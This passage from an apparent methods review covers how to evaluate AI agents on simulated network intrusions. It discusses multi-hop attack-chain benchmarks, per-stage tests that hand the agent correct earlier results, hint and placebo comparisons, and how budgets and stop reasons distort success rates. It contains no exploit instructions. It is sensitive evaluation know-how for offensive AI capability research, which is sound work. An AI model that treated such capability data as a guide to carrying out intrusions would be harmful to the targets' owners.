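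Counting an exhausted budget as a failure is still correct when measuring the chance of completing the step within the budget. Multiplying these rates across steps gives the end-to-end success rate under the same budget, but they underestimate p wherever more tokens would have helped.

Every log should include the reason a run stopped, because it varies so much between models. Across 852 failed runs in *Reveree*, 50% exhausted the budget and 25% ended because the agent gave up. But Codex gave up in 98% of its failures, whereas Claude Sonnet exhausted its budget in 95%. Reruns also suggest that many of the runs cut off by the budget were not close to success. When Benkraouda and colleagues reran these failures with a larger budget, Claude Opus 4.7 solved 14% of them and GPT-5 solved 10%. Some of those would probably have succeeded on a second attempt even with the original budget.

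Runs cut short by technical faults need a separate category. In *How Reliable Are AI Attackers Against a Fixed Vulnerable Target?*, Erdem (2026) ran each of four models 100 times against the same machine. Claude Sonnet 4 completed the attack in 61 runs, and an overloaded service interrupted the other 39. An earlier draft had classified those interruptions as refusals by the model, and only an audit of the full logs revealed the mistake.

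### RangeBench

RangeBench, the test that accompanies *RangeFactory*, provides completion rates for an unusually large set of 1,148 ranges, built from 287 attack chains. Each chain has three vulnerable machines, one in each layer of a simulated company network, and the agent has to compromise them in order. A hop means compromising one machine and using it to reach the next layer. Each chain appears in four networks, which contain the same vulnerable machines but different numbers of ordinary ones.

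Jiang, Wang and colleagues generated the ranges automatically and kept only the 1,148 of 1,840 candidates in which an AI agent, given guides to each vulnerability, completed the whole attack. The collection therefore leans toward chains that current agents can complete. The filter also excluded some solvable ranges, since a second model succeeded on 12 of 150 rejected ranges.

Four models then attempted every range once without the guides, with a limit of one hour and 300 turns. The private objectives recorded one-, two- and three-hop success within the same run, so all three measurements share the same entry point. In the setting that gave agents the most information about their targets, the results were:

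| Model | First hop | All three hops | Finished, of runs that made the first hop | Average completion rate at hops 2 and 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi-K3 | 73.8% | 55.7% | 75.5% | 87% |
| GLM-5.2 | 62.8% | 41.2% | 65.6% | 81% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 57.8% | 36.2% | 62.6% | 79% |
| GPT-5.6-Luna | 44.3% | 23.5% | 53.0% | 73% |

(The last column is the constant rate per hop that would produce the column before it.)

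Between 24.5% and 47.0% of the runs that breached the entry point failed to finish, which Jiang, Wang and colleagues call a "sustained-compromise gap". Some gap is inevitable because two hops remain after the entry point and no agent always completes them. Each model actually did better on the later hops it reached than on the first. Kimi-K3 completed the first hop in 73.8% of all runs and the second in 64.2%, so it completed 87.0% of the second hops it reached. Its rate on the third hop was 86.8%. If it had passed every hop at the first hop's rate, only 54% of the runs that breached the entry point would have finished. For all four models, more runs ended at the first hop than at the other two combined.

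The later completion rates do not show that the later hops were easier. Runs that made the first hop may have been those where the agent was already working well or faced a type of vulnerability it handles well. That selection raises the later completion rates. The one-hour time limit lowers them, since the median Kimi-K3 run lasted 44.6 minutes and an agent that reached the third machine late had little time left. Given these two effects, the later hops could be harder than the first, easier or equally difficult. Jiang, Wang and colleagues acknowledge that separating the difficulty of later hops from the difficulty of keeping track of a long attack would require runs that start from a standard foothold.

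The existing data could provide a partial answer because the chains reuse 213 vulnerabilities an average of four times each. When a vulnerability appears at different hops, an evaluator could compare its completion rates early and late in the chain. This would hold the vulnerability's difficulty roughly constant, but the selection of runs and the time remaining would still vary.

Differences between models are also hard to interpret because RangeBench counts refusals, early stops and exhausted budgets all as failures. GPT-5.6-Luna made a median of 86 tool calls per run, versus 138 to 152 for the other models, so its low completion rates may partly reflect a tendency to stop early.

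The four network sizes offer a cleaner comparison, because the chain stays the same:

| Model | Success, about 7 machines | Success, about 50 machines | Median minutes, about 7 machines | Median minutes, about 50 machines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi-K3 | 60.8% | 50.2% | 33.2 | 56.7 |
| GLM-5.2 | 46.1% | 36.0% | 34.4 | 60.0 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 40.9% | 30.6% | 35.7 | 63.7 |
| GPT-5.6-Luna | 29.0% | 19.2% | 19.0 | 35.0 |

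End-to-end success fell by about ten percentage points for every model, and tool calls rose by 51% to 74%. The vulnerabilities had not changed, so the agents' skill at exploiting them cannot explain the fall. The agents also knew which services were vulnerable, so much of the additional exploration was probably unnecessary. Spending effort on irrelevant machines is a failure of persistence in the sense used here. But the one-hour limit may explain much of the fall for three of the models, whose median times on the largest networks were near or above 60 minutes. (The recorded times include some overhead that did not count toward the limit.) The limit is a less likely explanation for GPT-5.6-Luna, which lost about as many points with a median time of 35 minutes.

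Jiang, Wang and colleagues treat the 287 chains as independent observations and apply a very conservative error bound. With that bound, none of these falls is clearly different from zero. The ordinary standard error of each fall is about four points if results on the same chain are independent, and smaller if they are positively correlated. A fall of about ten points in each of four models is therefore unlikely to be due to chance.

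### Coding failures from transcripts

Completion rates show where runs end, and the transcripts may show why. The 200 failed runs that Deng and colleagues sorted into capability gaps and complexity barriers came from five penetration-testing systems, 40 from each. Two researchers classified them independently before settling their disagreements by discussion. They recorded a capability gap when the agent described the right approach but could not carry it out. They recorded a complexity barrier when it had already used the necessary tools successfully but lost its way. The runs divided as follows:

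| Type of failure | Share of runs |
|---|---|
| **Capability gaps** | **42%** |
| Missing tool or incorrect syntax | 26% |
| Misread output or missing knowledge | 16% |
| **Complexity barriers** | **58%** |
| Forgotten context | 18% |
| Premature commitment to one path | 16% |
| Poor balance between exploring and exploiting | 12% |
| Failure to link completed stages | 12% |

Deng and colleagues argue that complexity barriers share one cause, an inability to judge a task's difficulty, and that this cause is "largely invariant" to the model. Their tests partly support this. On a Windows network of five machines, an agent using GPT-5.2 compromised two, and better tools did not change that. Adding a planner that estimates difficulty raised the total to three, and adding a separate memory raised it to four. But each of the five existing systems also compromised one more machine on this network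 when GPT-5 replaced GPT-4o, so the model matters on long tasks too. All these differences of one or two machines come from a single network. The shares in the table pool all the failed runs, so we cannot tell from them whether complexity barriers make up a smaller share of a stronger model's failures.

How runs end depends on the model. In Erdem's study, one small open-weight model declared the attack finished too early in 52 of 100 runs, while GPT-4o-mini reached its turn limit in 23. These endings could still share a cause, because an agent that has lost its way may either give up or continue until its budget runs out. The reason a run stopped and the reason it failed therefore need separate codes.

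A coding scheme for skill and persistence also has to specify what the agent knew when it went wrong. *MazeRunner* (2026) records a planning error only if the agent already had sufficient clues, and it classifies forgetting clues and abandoning a promising path too soon separately. Under the definitions used here, the planning error is a failure of skill and the other two are failures of persistence.

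Failure categories can overlap even when they are precisely defined. In *What Stops a Small Language Model From Driving a Database Agent* (2026), 147 of 2,100 failed runs met the definitions of both "clock" and "capability" failures. Capability was the smallest of the four classes, at 17.3%, when these runs were counted as clock failures, and the second largest, at 24.3%, when they were counted as capability failures. The same ambiguity arises when an agent exhausts its budget on an intrusion step it lacks the skill to perform. Coders can give such a run both labels and report how many runs have both, so that readers do not mistake a change in the order of the categories for a change in the agent.

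## Starting the agent partway through with correct earlier results

Transcripts cannot show how an agent would have handled a step it never reached. *Where Cyber Agents Struggle* (Lohrasbi, Mamun and colleagues, 2026) tested six models on simulated attacks inside a corporate network and analyzed the run that got furthest for each model and setting. In one scenario with ten subtasks, no agent reached the last three, so these runs contain no evidence about the agents' skill at those subtasks.

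A model can also appear to lack an ability because it never gets the chance to use it. In *Beyond End-to-End Success* (2026), Gemini 2.5 Flash mostly failed to obtain the earlier results it was supposed to reuse, which made it seem poor at reusing them. Scoring the ability only in runs that reach the relevant step avoids this mistake, but those runs are a selected sample. An evaluator can avoid both problems by starting every run at that step and supplying the correct earlier results.

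### State, facts and context

The evaluator can restore a network state by loading a copy of the range in which the earlier steps have already succeeded. The agent might then start with a working session on the second machine, for example. In ground-truth injection, the evaluator instead tells the agent the correct result of an earlier stage, such as which vulnerability a website has. Either method can be combined with a fresh context, in which the model begins with a short briefing and no record of earlier commands.

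A test of per-step skill that starts partway through has to set up the state that the earlier steps would have produced and tell the agent about it. For example, if the agent is supposed to control a machine already, the test has to give it actual control, which is of little use unless the agent knows it has it. The test can also start the agent with a fresh context, but this removes much of what makes a long run hard, including a crowded history and any false beliefs the agent has picked up.

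CyberPersistBench, described earlier, uses a restored state, since every task begins on a machine that is already compromised. Chen and colleagues also set six checkpoints within the stage, which show where it breaks down. GPT-5.6 Sol constructed a valid mechanism for keeping its access in 74.9% of tasks, but got the operating system to accept the mechanism in only 56.2%. The other four checkpoints together cost it just 11.4 points more. (Each figure counts the tasks on which at least one of three attempts succeeded.)

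*ChainSWE* (Jin, Tung and colleagues, 2026) separated the effects of code state and conversation history on coding agents. It tested seven models, with three ways of managing context, on 100 chains of about three related bugs each. Agents fixed 58.9% of bugs when the evaluators first installed correct fixes for all the earlier bugs in the chain, but only 36.5% when they worked on the code left by their own earlier fixes, with a fresh context for each bug. Carrying over the conversation history as well made almost no difference (36.9%), so the state of the code mattered far more than the history over these short chains.

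If the agent is allowed to retry, as in most published stage tests, a staged start measures the step completion rate, p. To measure per-step skill, q, the evaluator has to look only at first attempts.

The prepared start also needs checking. Chen and colleagues ran a reference solution for every task to confirm that it was solvable. In *APIFlow-Bench*, a test of long sequences of requests to online services, Wan, Nourian and colleagues (2026) added a second check for subtasks that depended on earlier ones. They ran only the final part of the reference solution from the original starting state and required it to fail. On a cyber range, the same check would confirm that the earlier steps are necessary.

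### Telling the agent which vulnerability to exploit

*Decoupling Reconnaissance and Exploitation* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2026) used ground-truth injection on 70 vulnerable web applications. An agent first had to identify the vulnerability in each application. If it failed, the evaluators paused the run and added the vulnerability's public identifier to the prompt, and the agent then tried to exploit the vulnerability.

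The study uses two metrics. Targeted vulnerability recall is the number of vulnerabilities the agent identified divided by the number of sites. Functional success rate is the number it exploited divided by the number of sites that entered the exploitation phase. The evaluators named every vulnerability the agent missed, so all the sites entered that phase and both metrics have the same denominator.

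Two of the five agents attempted all 70 sites, each with two models. They did so with and without a knowledge base of verified exploit templates:

| Agent and model | Found, no knowledge base | Exploited, no knowledge base | Found, with knowledge base | Exploited, with knowledge base |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hexstrike-AI, Gemini 3 Pro | 54.3% | 61.4% | 87.1% | 81.4% |
| Hexstrike-AI, GPT-5 | 47.1% | 54.3% | 80.0% | 77.1% |
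| CyberStrikeAI, Gemini 3 Pro | 61.4% | 55.7% | 84.3% | 77.1% |
| CyberStrikeAI, GPT-5 | 45.7% | 44.3% | 87.1% | 64.3% |

Yu and colleagues emphasize the first row, where the agent exploited more vulnerabilities than it found. The difference is five sites out of 70. CyberStrikeAI shows the reverse with both models, so these results do not show that reconnaissance is generally the weaker stage.

All five agents, using Gemini 3 Pro, also attempted a subset of 50 sites. Hexstrike-AI found 90% and exploited 90% with the knowledge base, the study's highest functional success rate, but found 54% and exploited 66% without it. The abstract reports a substantial capability gap between the 90.0% maximum and a reconnaissance rate of about 50%, but the first figure comes from runs with the knowledge base and the second from runs without it.

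The rise from 66% to 90% came from the exploit templates, which show the agent how to perform the step. Successful reconnaissance would not have given it that information. Across the five agents, the templates raised exploitation success by 8 to 24 percentage points. The result without templates is the better estimate of what an agent can do after correct reconnaissance, because the result with them measures how well it adapts a known exploit.

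Other knowledge bases have been less helpful. In *Hackers or Hallucinators?*, Peng, Li and colleagues (2026) removed the knowledge base from six penetration-testing systems, and three improved significantly, including one that rose from 83 points to 90. Poorly matched entries had misled the agents. Knowledge bases helped consistently only when they contained validated exploits for specific known vulnerabilities, which Yu and colleagues supplied.

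Even a bare identifier can reveal too much, because a model may remember published exploits for that vulnerability from its training. Yu and colleagues suggest that future tests supply only the vulnerability's location and general class. An identifier also leaves out what an agent would have learned about the site from its own reconnaissance. Knowing the name is often not enough to exploit the vulnerability. In about 57% of the runs that Peng and colleagues examined on a challenge with a publicly known vulnerability, agents identified it correctly but failed to build a working exploit.

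### Correcting one stage after another

Yang, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *PentestEval*, divided penetration testing into six stages and wrote 346 tasks across 12 scenarios. In more than 3,000 stage tests, each of nine models received the experts' answer to the preceding stage. The models are old by now (the set includes GPT-3.5 Turbo and Claude 3.7), so the design is of more interest than the scores. A fixed set of tools performs information collection, which leaves five stages that test the model:

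| Stage | Average score | What the score measures |
|---|---|---|
| Weakness gathering | 0.29 | Overlap with the experts' list |
| Weakness filtering | 0.55 | Overlap with the experts' list |
| Attack decision-making | 0.25 | Agreement with the experts' priorities |
| Exploit generation | 0.26 | Share of exploits that work |
| Exploit revision | 0.60 | Share of broken exploits repaired |

The study also included 180 end-to-end tests with GPT-4o. A simple pipeline that performs the stages in order succeeded in 31% of its runs. PentestGPT, an assistant that suggests actions, succeeded in 39% when a human carried them out and 31% when an agent did. Two fully autonomous systems succeeded in 3% and 6%.

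Multiplying the stage scores does not predict the result of the whole pipeline. GPT-4o's own scores for the first four stages in the table multiply to about 2%, far below the pipeline's 31%. Three of those four scores are not success rates. For example, an agent that finds only a third of the weaknesses on the experts' list can still succeed if that third includes the one it needs. Exploit revision also repairs failures from the stage before it, so the two stages do not both have to succeed.

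Yang and colleagues learned more by correcting the pipeline's intermediate results one after another. With the correct list of weaknesses, end-to-end success rose from 31% to 50%. Correcting the filtering as well raised it to 53%, and correcting the attack decisions too raised it to 67%. (These rates may be slightly low. The paper's counts of complete and partial successes imply at least 56%, 58% and 72%.)

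The remaining failures came from generating and revising exploits. The evaluators did not correct these steps because a correct exploit would have been the answer. How much each correction helped depends on the order in which the corrections were made. Correct filtering added little once the list of weaknesses was right, but it might have added more to a list full of errors.

AgentCyberRange also reports separate scores for two stages, but the stages do not form a chain. Besides the eight ranges, which test post-exploitation (expansion through an internal network), it has a set of web exploitation tasks. GPT-5.5 found and exploited 16.1% of the 110 vulnerabilities in the web tasks and compromised 31.7% of the targets in the ranges. The two tracks use different targets and budgets. The web score also counts every vulnerability, whereas an intruder may need only one to get in.

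In the post-exploitation track, Liu and colleagues gave agents the address of an entry point that they first had to break into, so the track is not a true staged start. An agent that fails to break in scores nothing for later movement through the network, however skilled it might be at that movement. Starting the same runs from an established foothold on the entry machine would remove this problem.

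### Estimating the cost of chaining

Multiplying an agent's success rates on stages started from correct earlier results gives a predicted success rate for the whole attack. If an agent completes each of six stages 90% of the time, the prediction is 0.9^6, or 53%. If it completes the full attack in only 30% of runs, then chaining the stages lowers its success rate by an estimated 23 percentage points. Its average completion rate within the chain is about 82% per stage.

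A loss of persistence could explain the gap, but so could the test design. If each stage test has a full token budget while all six stages of the complete attack share one, the staged runs have an unfair advantage. The budget for a stage test should be close to what complete runs typically have left when they reach that stage.

The gap between the predicted and observed rates could also be due to chance. With 20 runs of each stage, the 95% interval for the prediction is about 37% to 76%. With 20 runs of the full attack, the interval for the observed 30% is about 15% to 52%, so the two overlap widely. With 100 runs of each stage and 100 of the full attack, the intervals would narrow to about 45–62% and 22–40%, and the gap would be hard to attribute to chance.

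The prediction also assumes that the agent's results at different stages are unrelated across tasks. For example, suppose an agent's results on each of ten test networks never vary, and it fails each of six stages on exactly one network, so its average completion rate at every stage is 90%. If it fails every stage on the same network, it completes the whole attack on nine of the ten networks, but if it fails each stage on a different network, it completes the attack on only four. Evaluators can avoid this problem by testing all the stages on the same tasks, multiplying the stage completion rates within each task, and then averaging the results across tasks.

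However, correlation cannot explain a success rate of 30%. If each of six stages fails in 10% of cases, at most 60% of runs can fail, so at least 40% should succeed whatever the correlation. If the observed rate is below that floor, then, sampling error aside, the agent did worse at some stages within the chain than it did from correct starts. The floor is one minus the sum of the stage failure rates. It is useful for short chains with high completion rates, but for 32 steps with 95% completion rates it is below zero, so it is uninformative.

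The results of Yu and colleagues show how correlation affects a real prediction. Without the knowledge base, the five agents made 250 attempts on the 50-site subset. They found the vulnerability in 134 and exploited it in 142. Yu and colleagues counted 51 cases in which an agent missed a vulnerability but exploited it once told. If all of these come from the same 250 attempts, the results divide as follows:

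| How the agent learned of the vulnerability | Attempts | Exploited | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Found it unaided | 134 | 91 | 68% |
| Evaluators named it | 116 | 51 | 44% |

Multiplying the two averages (53.6% found and 56.8% exploited) predicts that agents would both find and exploit 30% of the vulnerabilities unaided. They did so in 36% of attempts. The estimate is too low because agents exploited the vulnerabilities they had found more often than those they had missed.

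In *ChainSWE*, the corresponding comparison shows only a small difference. Agents fixed every bug in 20.0% of the chains when they started each bug from correct code, and in 17.0% when they worked through the chains on their own code, although their success rate per bug was 22 points lower in the second case. The per-bug rate fell further because agents continued after a failed fix, so later bugs often started from faulty code in chains that had already failed. An intrusion agent that fails a compulsory step never reaches the next one, so much of that per-bug fall would not occur in a range unless errors went unnoticed. Jin and colleagues also kept only chains in which a reference model had fixed more than half of the bugs from correct starts, so the figures apply to fairly tractable chains.

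Observed success can even be far higher than predicted. Wan and colleagues ran 19 models on chains of 20 subtasks. Multiplying the success rates of the separate subtasks predicted 41.4%, but the models completed 74.4%. (That figure leaves out a few groups of chains that no model ever passed. Including them lowers it to 61%, still well above the prediction.)

This result does not mean that chaining made the agents better. Most subtasks in these chains did not depend on one another, and the grader checked earlier results only where something later required them. Successful runs made a median of 14 calls for 20 nominal subtasks. Each separate test also required a correctly structured final answer, while a chain required only one, so multiplying the separate success rates counts the risk of a badly structured answer 20 times. Answers were the main weakness, since 77% of the failed chain runs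 had reached the correct final state and failed only in delivering the result. Stage tests in a cyber range would cause the same distortion if each required a report.

### The objection to perfect handovers

In a real attack chain, an agent usually reaches a late stage with a long record of failed commands and perhaps a false belief about the network. It also has useful details that a short briefing omits, such as how a server responded to earlier requests. A critic can reasonably object that starting the agent from perfect results measures its performance in a situation that no real attack would produce.

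There is evidence for both parts of the objection. Deng and colleagues recorded failures to link completed stages, which a correct briefing would hide. The 68% and 44% exploitation rates in the study by Yu and colleagues would be expected if agents benefit from their own reconnaissance, but also if vulnerabilities that are hard to find are hard to exploit. To separate these explanations, evaluators could take the vulnerabilities an agent found unaided, give the agent only their names in a fresh context, and see whether its success rate falls.

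A handover can also remove part of the task. In one PentestEval scenario, every tool obtained the same fragment of source code, which pointed to the next weakness. PentestGPT followed it up only after other approaches had failed, and another tool never did. An agent that starts with a correct list of weaknesses does not have to notice the clue in that fragment.

Testing stages separately can miss damage that a later stage does to earlier work. In *FeatureArc* (2026), coding agents extended a program in several stages. They passed the first stage in 62.7% of runs, but the complete program worked in only 28.5%. Another 13.2% of runs first failed at a later stage. That leaves about 21% of runs, which seem to have passed the tests for each stage in turn but failed the final test of the whole program. A similar failure in a range would be an agent reaching a new machine but cutting off its own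 route back to the previous one.

The main reply is that the clean handover is deliberate, because clutter and lost information are problems of persistence, which a test of skill has to remove. This answers the objection for measuring skill, but not for forecasting a complete attack from the stage score. Estimating how much chaining the stages reduces success also remains difficult, because clutter lowers success in the full chain while useful details raise it. These effects can cancel out, so a gap near zero does not prove that the agent keeps track of its work well.

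Evaluators can make the handover more realistic and still control it. When building their chains, Wan and colleagues based each new subtask on the workspace and side effects left by a run that had passed the previous one. A range evaluator could similarly save the network state from several successful runs, including untidy ones, and start new runs from each. Starting one run from each state with the original history and another with a short briefing would show what the history contributes. The negligible effect of history in *ChainSWE* is weak evidence about ranges, because its agents had at most 100 turns per bug and an attack on a range can last far longer.

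A failure from a staged start shows a lack of skill only if the briefing was complete. If the briefing left out something the earlier stages would have revealed, the agent may have failed because it lacked that information. The 65 attempts in which agents knew only a vulnerability's name and could not exploit it may include failures from both missing skill and missing information. An evaluator can check a briefing by giving it to a human expert who has not seen the earlier stages and asking them to complete the step from the same starting state.

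## Comparing runs with and without hints

An evaluator can also leave the whole attack in place and compare guided runs, in which the agent receives hints or an ordered list of subtasks, with unguided runs, in which it receives neither. Hints can raise success in several ways, some of which are unrelated to persistence. A higher success rate in guided runs therefore does not by itself show that the agent had the skill for each step and lacked only the persistence to connect them.

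### What a hint can change

| Hint | Likely reason for a gain |
|---|---|
| A list of subtasks in order | The agent had planned poorly |
| A fact the agent has not found | Its reconnaissance was incomplete |
| The result of a step, such as a working password | Fewer steps remain |
| A reminder of a fact the agent has already found | It had lost track of the fact |
| Encouragement to continue | It would have given up too early |

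A gain from a reminder or from encouragement points fairly directly to persistence. A gain from a list of subtasks is ambiguous, because planning involves both skill and persistence. A new fact mainly makes up for weak reconnaissance. (Ground-truth injection, described earlier, is a strong hint of this kind.)

A hint that shortens the attack raises the success rate even if the agent performs every remaining step as before. An agent that completes each step 95% of the time will complete a 32-step attack 19% of the time. If a hint lets it skip eight of those steps, its success rate rises to 29%.

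A message can also affect the agent regardless of its content. It may interrupt an agent that keeps repeating a failed command, or distract one that was using the right approach.

Anthropic ran its models on two versions of ExploitBench, a test of exploit development, each with a limit of 300 turns. In the "nudged" version, the scaffold prompts a model that stops too early to use its remaining turns, and warns a model close to the limit to wrap up. These hints concern only the turn budget, so any gain from them would come mainly from using it better, which is part of persistence. Measuring that gain requires separate results for the two versions, but Anthropic's September 2026 system card for Claude Mythos 5.1 combines them in its total of 222 full exploits in 410 runs.

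### Cybench

An early comparison of guided and unguided runs on security tasks comes from Zhang, Perry and colleagues (2024), in *Cybench*. They collected 40 tasks from four professional-level CTF competitions and divided each task into subtasks. Each subtask is a question, such as which file contains the flaw, and the last one asks for the flag. The benchmark has three scores:

- Unguided performance is the share of tasks in which the agent finds the flag without seeing the subtasks.
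- Subtask-guided performance is the share of tasks in which it finds the flag after working through the earlier subtasks.
- Subtask performance is the average fraction of a task's subtasks that it answers correctly, including the last.

The results for four of the eight models were:

| Model | Unguided | Subtask-guided | Subtasks answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 17.5% | 15.0% | 43.9% |
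| GPT-4o | 12.5% | 17.5% | 28.7% |
| OpenAI o1-preview | 10.0% | 10.0% | 46.8% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 7.5% | 15.0% | 20.5% |

OpenAI's o1-preview had the highest subtask score of the eight models, yet it found the flag in only four of the 40 tasks, with or without guidance. Guidance puts the subtasks in order for the agent, so guided runs should have succeeded more often if poor planning had been the main obstacle. The low flag count is therefore probably not mainly a failure of persistence, in which the model can do the subtasks but cannot put them together.

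A lack of skill at the last step explains the figures better. If every task had five subtasks, o1-preview's scores would mean that it answered 56% of the earlier questions but found the flag only 10% of the time. Answering a question about a flaw is usually easier than exploiting it. In the hardest task, the subtasks pointed to the right technique, but no model could carry it out.

The evidence is still weak, because the guided and unguided runs also had different action limits. Unguided agents had 15 actions for the whole task, while guided agents had five for each subtask. On a task with five subtasks, a guided agent had 25 actions in total but only five for the final subtask, which may have been too few. In both kinds of run, the agent's memory held only the initial prompt and its last three responses with their results.

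The questions also revealed facts. In an example from Zhang and colleagues, one question was which file contained a particular flaw, and the next included that file's name. GPT-4o got the first question wrong and the second right, and went on to find the flag.

Chance also affects these comparisons. If a model solves four of 40 tasks, the 95% confidence interval for its success rate is about 4% to 23%. Together, the eight models succeeded in 31 of 320 attempts without guidance and 35 of 320 with it. Four models improved, three got worse and one stayed the same.

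Zhang and colleagues also gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o three attempts per task with each of four scaffolds. Guidance raised the share of solved tasks in six of the eight model-scaffold combinations and left it unchanged in the other two. The largest gain, from 10% to 20%, was for GPT-4o with a scaffold that kept a terminal session open. The effect of guidance may therefore depend on the scaffold and the number of attempts as well as on the model.

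Cybench can no longer support this comparison for leading models. In April 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos Preview had solved each of the 35 Cybench challenges it tried on all ten attempts, which leaves no room for hints to improve the score. Anthropic judged the benchmark no longer informative enough about frontier models, and Cybench is not among the four cyber tests in the September system card. Other benchmarks have this problem too. Axios' *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing existing tests* (2026) cites a warning from Stanford's AI Index that models now reach the ceiling within months on tests meant to stay difficult for years.

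### Information levels in RangeBench

RangeBench, the large set of three-machine attack chains described earlier, still leaves room for improvement. Its evaluators varied how much agents knew at the start. Each level adds to the one before, and the percentages are end-to-end success rates:

| Level | Information added | Kimi-K3 | GLM-5.2 | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | GPT-5.6-Luna |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
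| L0 | Entry address and objective | 15.4% | 10.8% | 8.1% | 4.5% |
| L1 | Layout of the network | 20.1% | 14.9% | 11.7% | 6.6% |
| L2 | Target services, their known vulnerabilities, and required credentials | 55.7% | 41.2% | 36.2% | 23.5% |

No level included instructions for exploiting the vulnerabilities. The network layout helped only a little, while the information added at L2 roughly tripled success. Under the very conservative error bound that Jiang, Wang and colleagues use, a difference has to exceed 16 points to be clearly above zero. All four models improved by more than that from L1 to L2. They also all improved from L0 to L1, but none by more than 16 points.

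L2 saves the agent much of the reconnaissance and supplies credentials that it would otherwise have to find. It also names public vulnerabilities, which Jiang, Wang and colleagues acknowledge a model may remember from its training. The jump at L2 therefore does not measure persistence. L2 may still help persistence indirectly, since an agent with less to discover has less to keep track of and more of its hour left for the attack. To separate these effects, evaluators would have to add the pieces of information one at a time.

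In further tests, Kimi-K3 compromised the first machine in 52.5% of L1 runs and finished 38% of those. At L2, the figures were 73.7% and 76%. L2 also identifies the vulnerabilities on the second and third machines, so the agent had an easier task at each of them. The doubled finishing rate therefore doesn't by itself show better persistence after the initial break-in.

Comparing the size of the jump between models is also risky, because an equal gain per machine adds more to end-to-end success when the starting rate is higher. Kimi-K3 gained 36 points from L1 to L2 and GPT-5.6-Luna gained 17. If each model's completion rate is the same at all three machines, the information raised that rate by 21 to 24 points for every model. The larger end-to-end gain therefore may not mean that Kimi-K3 made much better use of the information.

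### A study with a placebo message

*Beyond End-to-End Success* tests one specific hint and controls for the effect of receiving any message at all. In its main task, the agent has to reuse information after a delay. It must find a randomly generated value, learn where it will need that value, carry out a fixed sequence of other actions, and then supply the value to obtain the final result. The short, medium and long variants differ only in the number of intermediate actions, which is 2, 8 and 20 respectively.

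The researchers first identified the gating checkpoint, their term for the earliest point at which the agent could use the ability they wanted to test. In this task, an agent passes it only when the exact value appears in output the agent receives, so trying the right command is not enough. The researchers reported the share of runs in which the agent saw the value, the success rate among those runs, and end-to-end success.

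Gemini 2.5 Flash succeeded in five of 15 initial runs, with five runs for each variant. It observed the value in only those five runs and one other, so nine of its ten failures came before it had anything to reuse. The stronger Gemini 2.5 Pro succeeded in all 15.

These runs provide little evidence on whether longer sequences are harder. Flash observed the value in one short run, one medium run and four long runs, but the intermediate actions come after the observation, so the number of these actions cannot explain the difference. Pro completed all 150 intermediate actions in its runs, but its true failure rate could still be as high as 2% per action. A rate of 2% per step would stop almost half of attacks on a 32-step range before they finished.

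The researchers first tried reminding the agent of the exact value it had already observed, which could have tested persistence directly. They ran five pairs, each with one reminder run and one placebo run, but both runs got far enough to receive the message in only two pairs. All four of those runs succeeded, so the researchers learned nothing about the reminder's effect.

In the transcripts of the earlier failures, Flash repeatedly tried to log in to one service when it should have been exploring the others. The researchers then wrote a message that told the agent which services were web services and which one accepted remote logins. The message did not reveal the value, the file that contained it, or any credentials.

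The main experiment used the medium variant and 92 seeds. A seed is a number that fixes the randomly generated details of a task, so runs with the same seed face the same environment. For each seed, the agent made one run with the useful message, one with a placebo and one with no message. The placebo had the same number of bytes and lines as the useful message but contained no guidance. Each message arrived after the agent's second completed command, however well the run was going.

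The researchers later repeated the experiment with Gemini 3.7 Flash, using the same seeds and messages. After they excluded runs cut short by technical faults, 87 pairs remained for the older model and 91 for the newer one:

| Result | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Gemini 3.7 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Observed the value, useful message | 95.4% | 79.1% |
| Observed the value, placebo | 65.5% | 98.9% |
| Pairs in which only the useful-message run observed it | 29 | 1 |
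| Pairs in which only the placebo run observed it | 3 | 19 |
| End-to-end success, useful message | 94.3% | 30.8% |
| End-to-end success, placebo | 64.4% | 44.0% |
| Success among all runs that observed the value | 97.6% | 36.1% |

(The last row also includes runs with no message.)

The researchers compared the two messages with McNemar's test, which uses only the pairs whose two runs had different results. If the content of the message made no difference, each of these pairs would be equally likely to favor either message, like the toss of a coin. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, 32 pairs differed and only three favored the placebo. The chance of a split at least this uneven in either direction is:

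p = 2 × (1 + 32 + 496 + 4,960) / 2^32 ≈ 0.0000026

The numbers in brackets are how many ways zero, one, two or three of the 32 pairs could favor the placebo. The same calculation for Gemini 3.7 Flash, with one pair against 19, gives about 0.00004. Both effects are very unlikely to be due to chance, and they are in opposite directions.

For Gemini 2.5 Flash, the useful message also reduces survivorship bias, because the model observed the value in nearly all runs with the message. It succeeded in 86 of the 88 runs where it observed the value, so it could evidently retain a value through eight intermediate actions.

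It is less clear whether the earlier failures reflect poor skill or poor persistence. The message supplied a fact the agent needed for reconnaissance, which suggests a lack of skill. But an agent that repeats a failing login has also not abandoned an unproductive path, which counts here as poor persistence. The agent's logs could help settle this. If they already contained enough information to tell the services apart, the message was closer to a reminder than a new fact.

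Gemini 3.7 Flash had a different weakness. With the placebo, it observed the value in all but one run but finished less often than the older model. Most of its failures came after the observation, and the study does not establish why. The model may have lost track of the value or made a mistake in the intermediate actions. The researchers also kept the limits from the earlier experiment, including 1,024 output tokens per response and an automatic stop after 12 consecutive formatting errors. These may have contributed to the failures because they could penalize a model that writes longer responses. The hint that repeats the value was uninformative for Gemini 2.5 Flash, but it would be a much better test of Gemini 3.7 Flash because nearly all of the newer model's runs get far enough to receive it.

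Three other tasks in the study had design problems that a success rate alone would not reveal:

- In a second test of delayed reuse, Gemini 2.5 Flash succeeded in four of five short runs and two of five long ones. It found the secret in all five long runs, but the long variant also required the agent to discover an additional route, and three runs failed there. The lower score is therefore not evidence of forgetting.
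- In a test of recovery from a blocked strategy, both Gemini 2.5 models succeeded in all 30 runs, so the task could not distinguish between them.
- A test of how agents respond to repeated ambiguous results never produced a second ambiguous result in 20 runs, because the agents generally switched strategies after the first.

### Designing a fair comparison

For Gemini 3.7 Flash, the study's totals imply that about 24% of runs with no message succeeded, compared with 30.8% with the useful message and 44.0% with the placebo. An evaluator who had compared the useful message only with no message would probably have concluded that it helped slightly, even though runs with the placebo succeeded more often. The gap between the placebo and no message is surprising, and the researchers had not planned to test it, so it may partly be chance. It is still large enough that evaluators should not assume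 a placebo has no effect.

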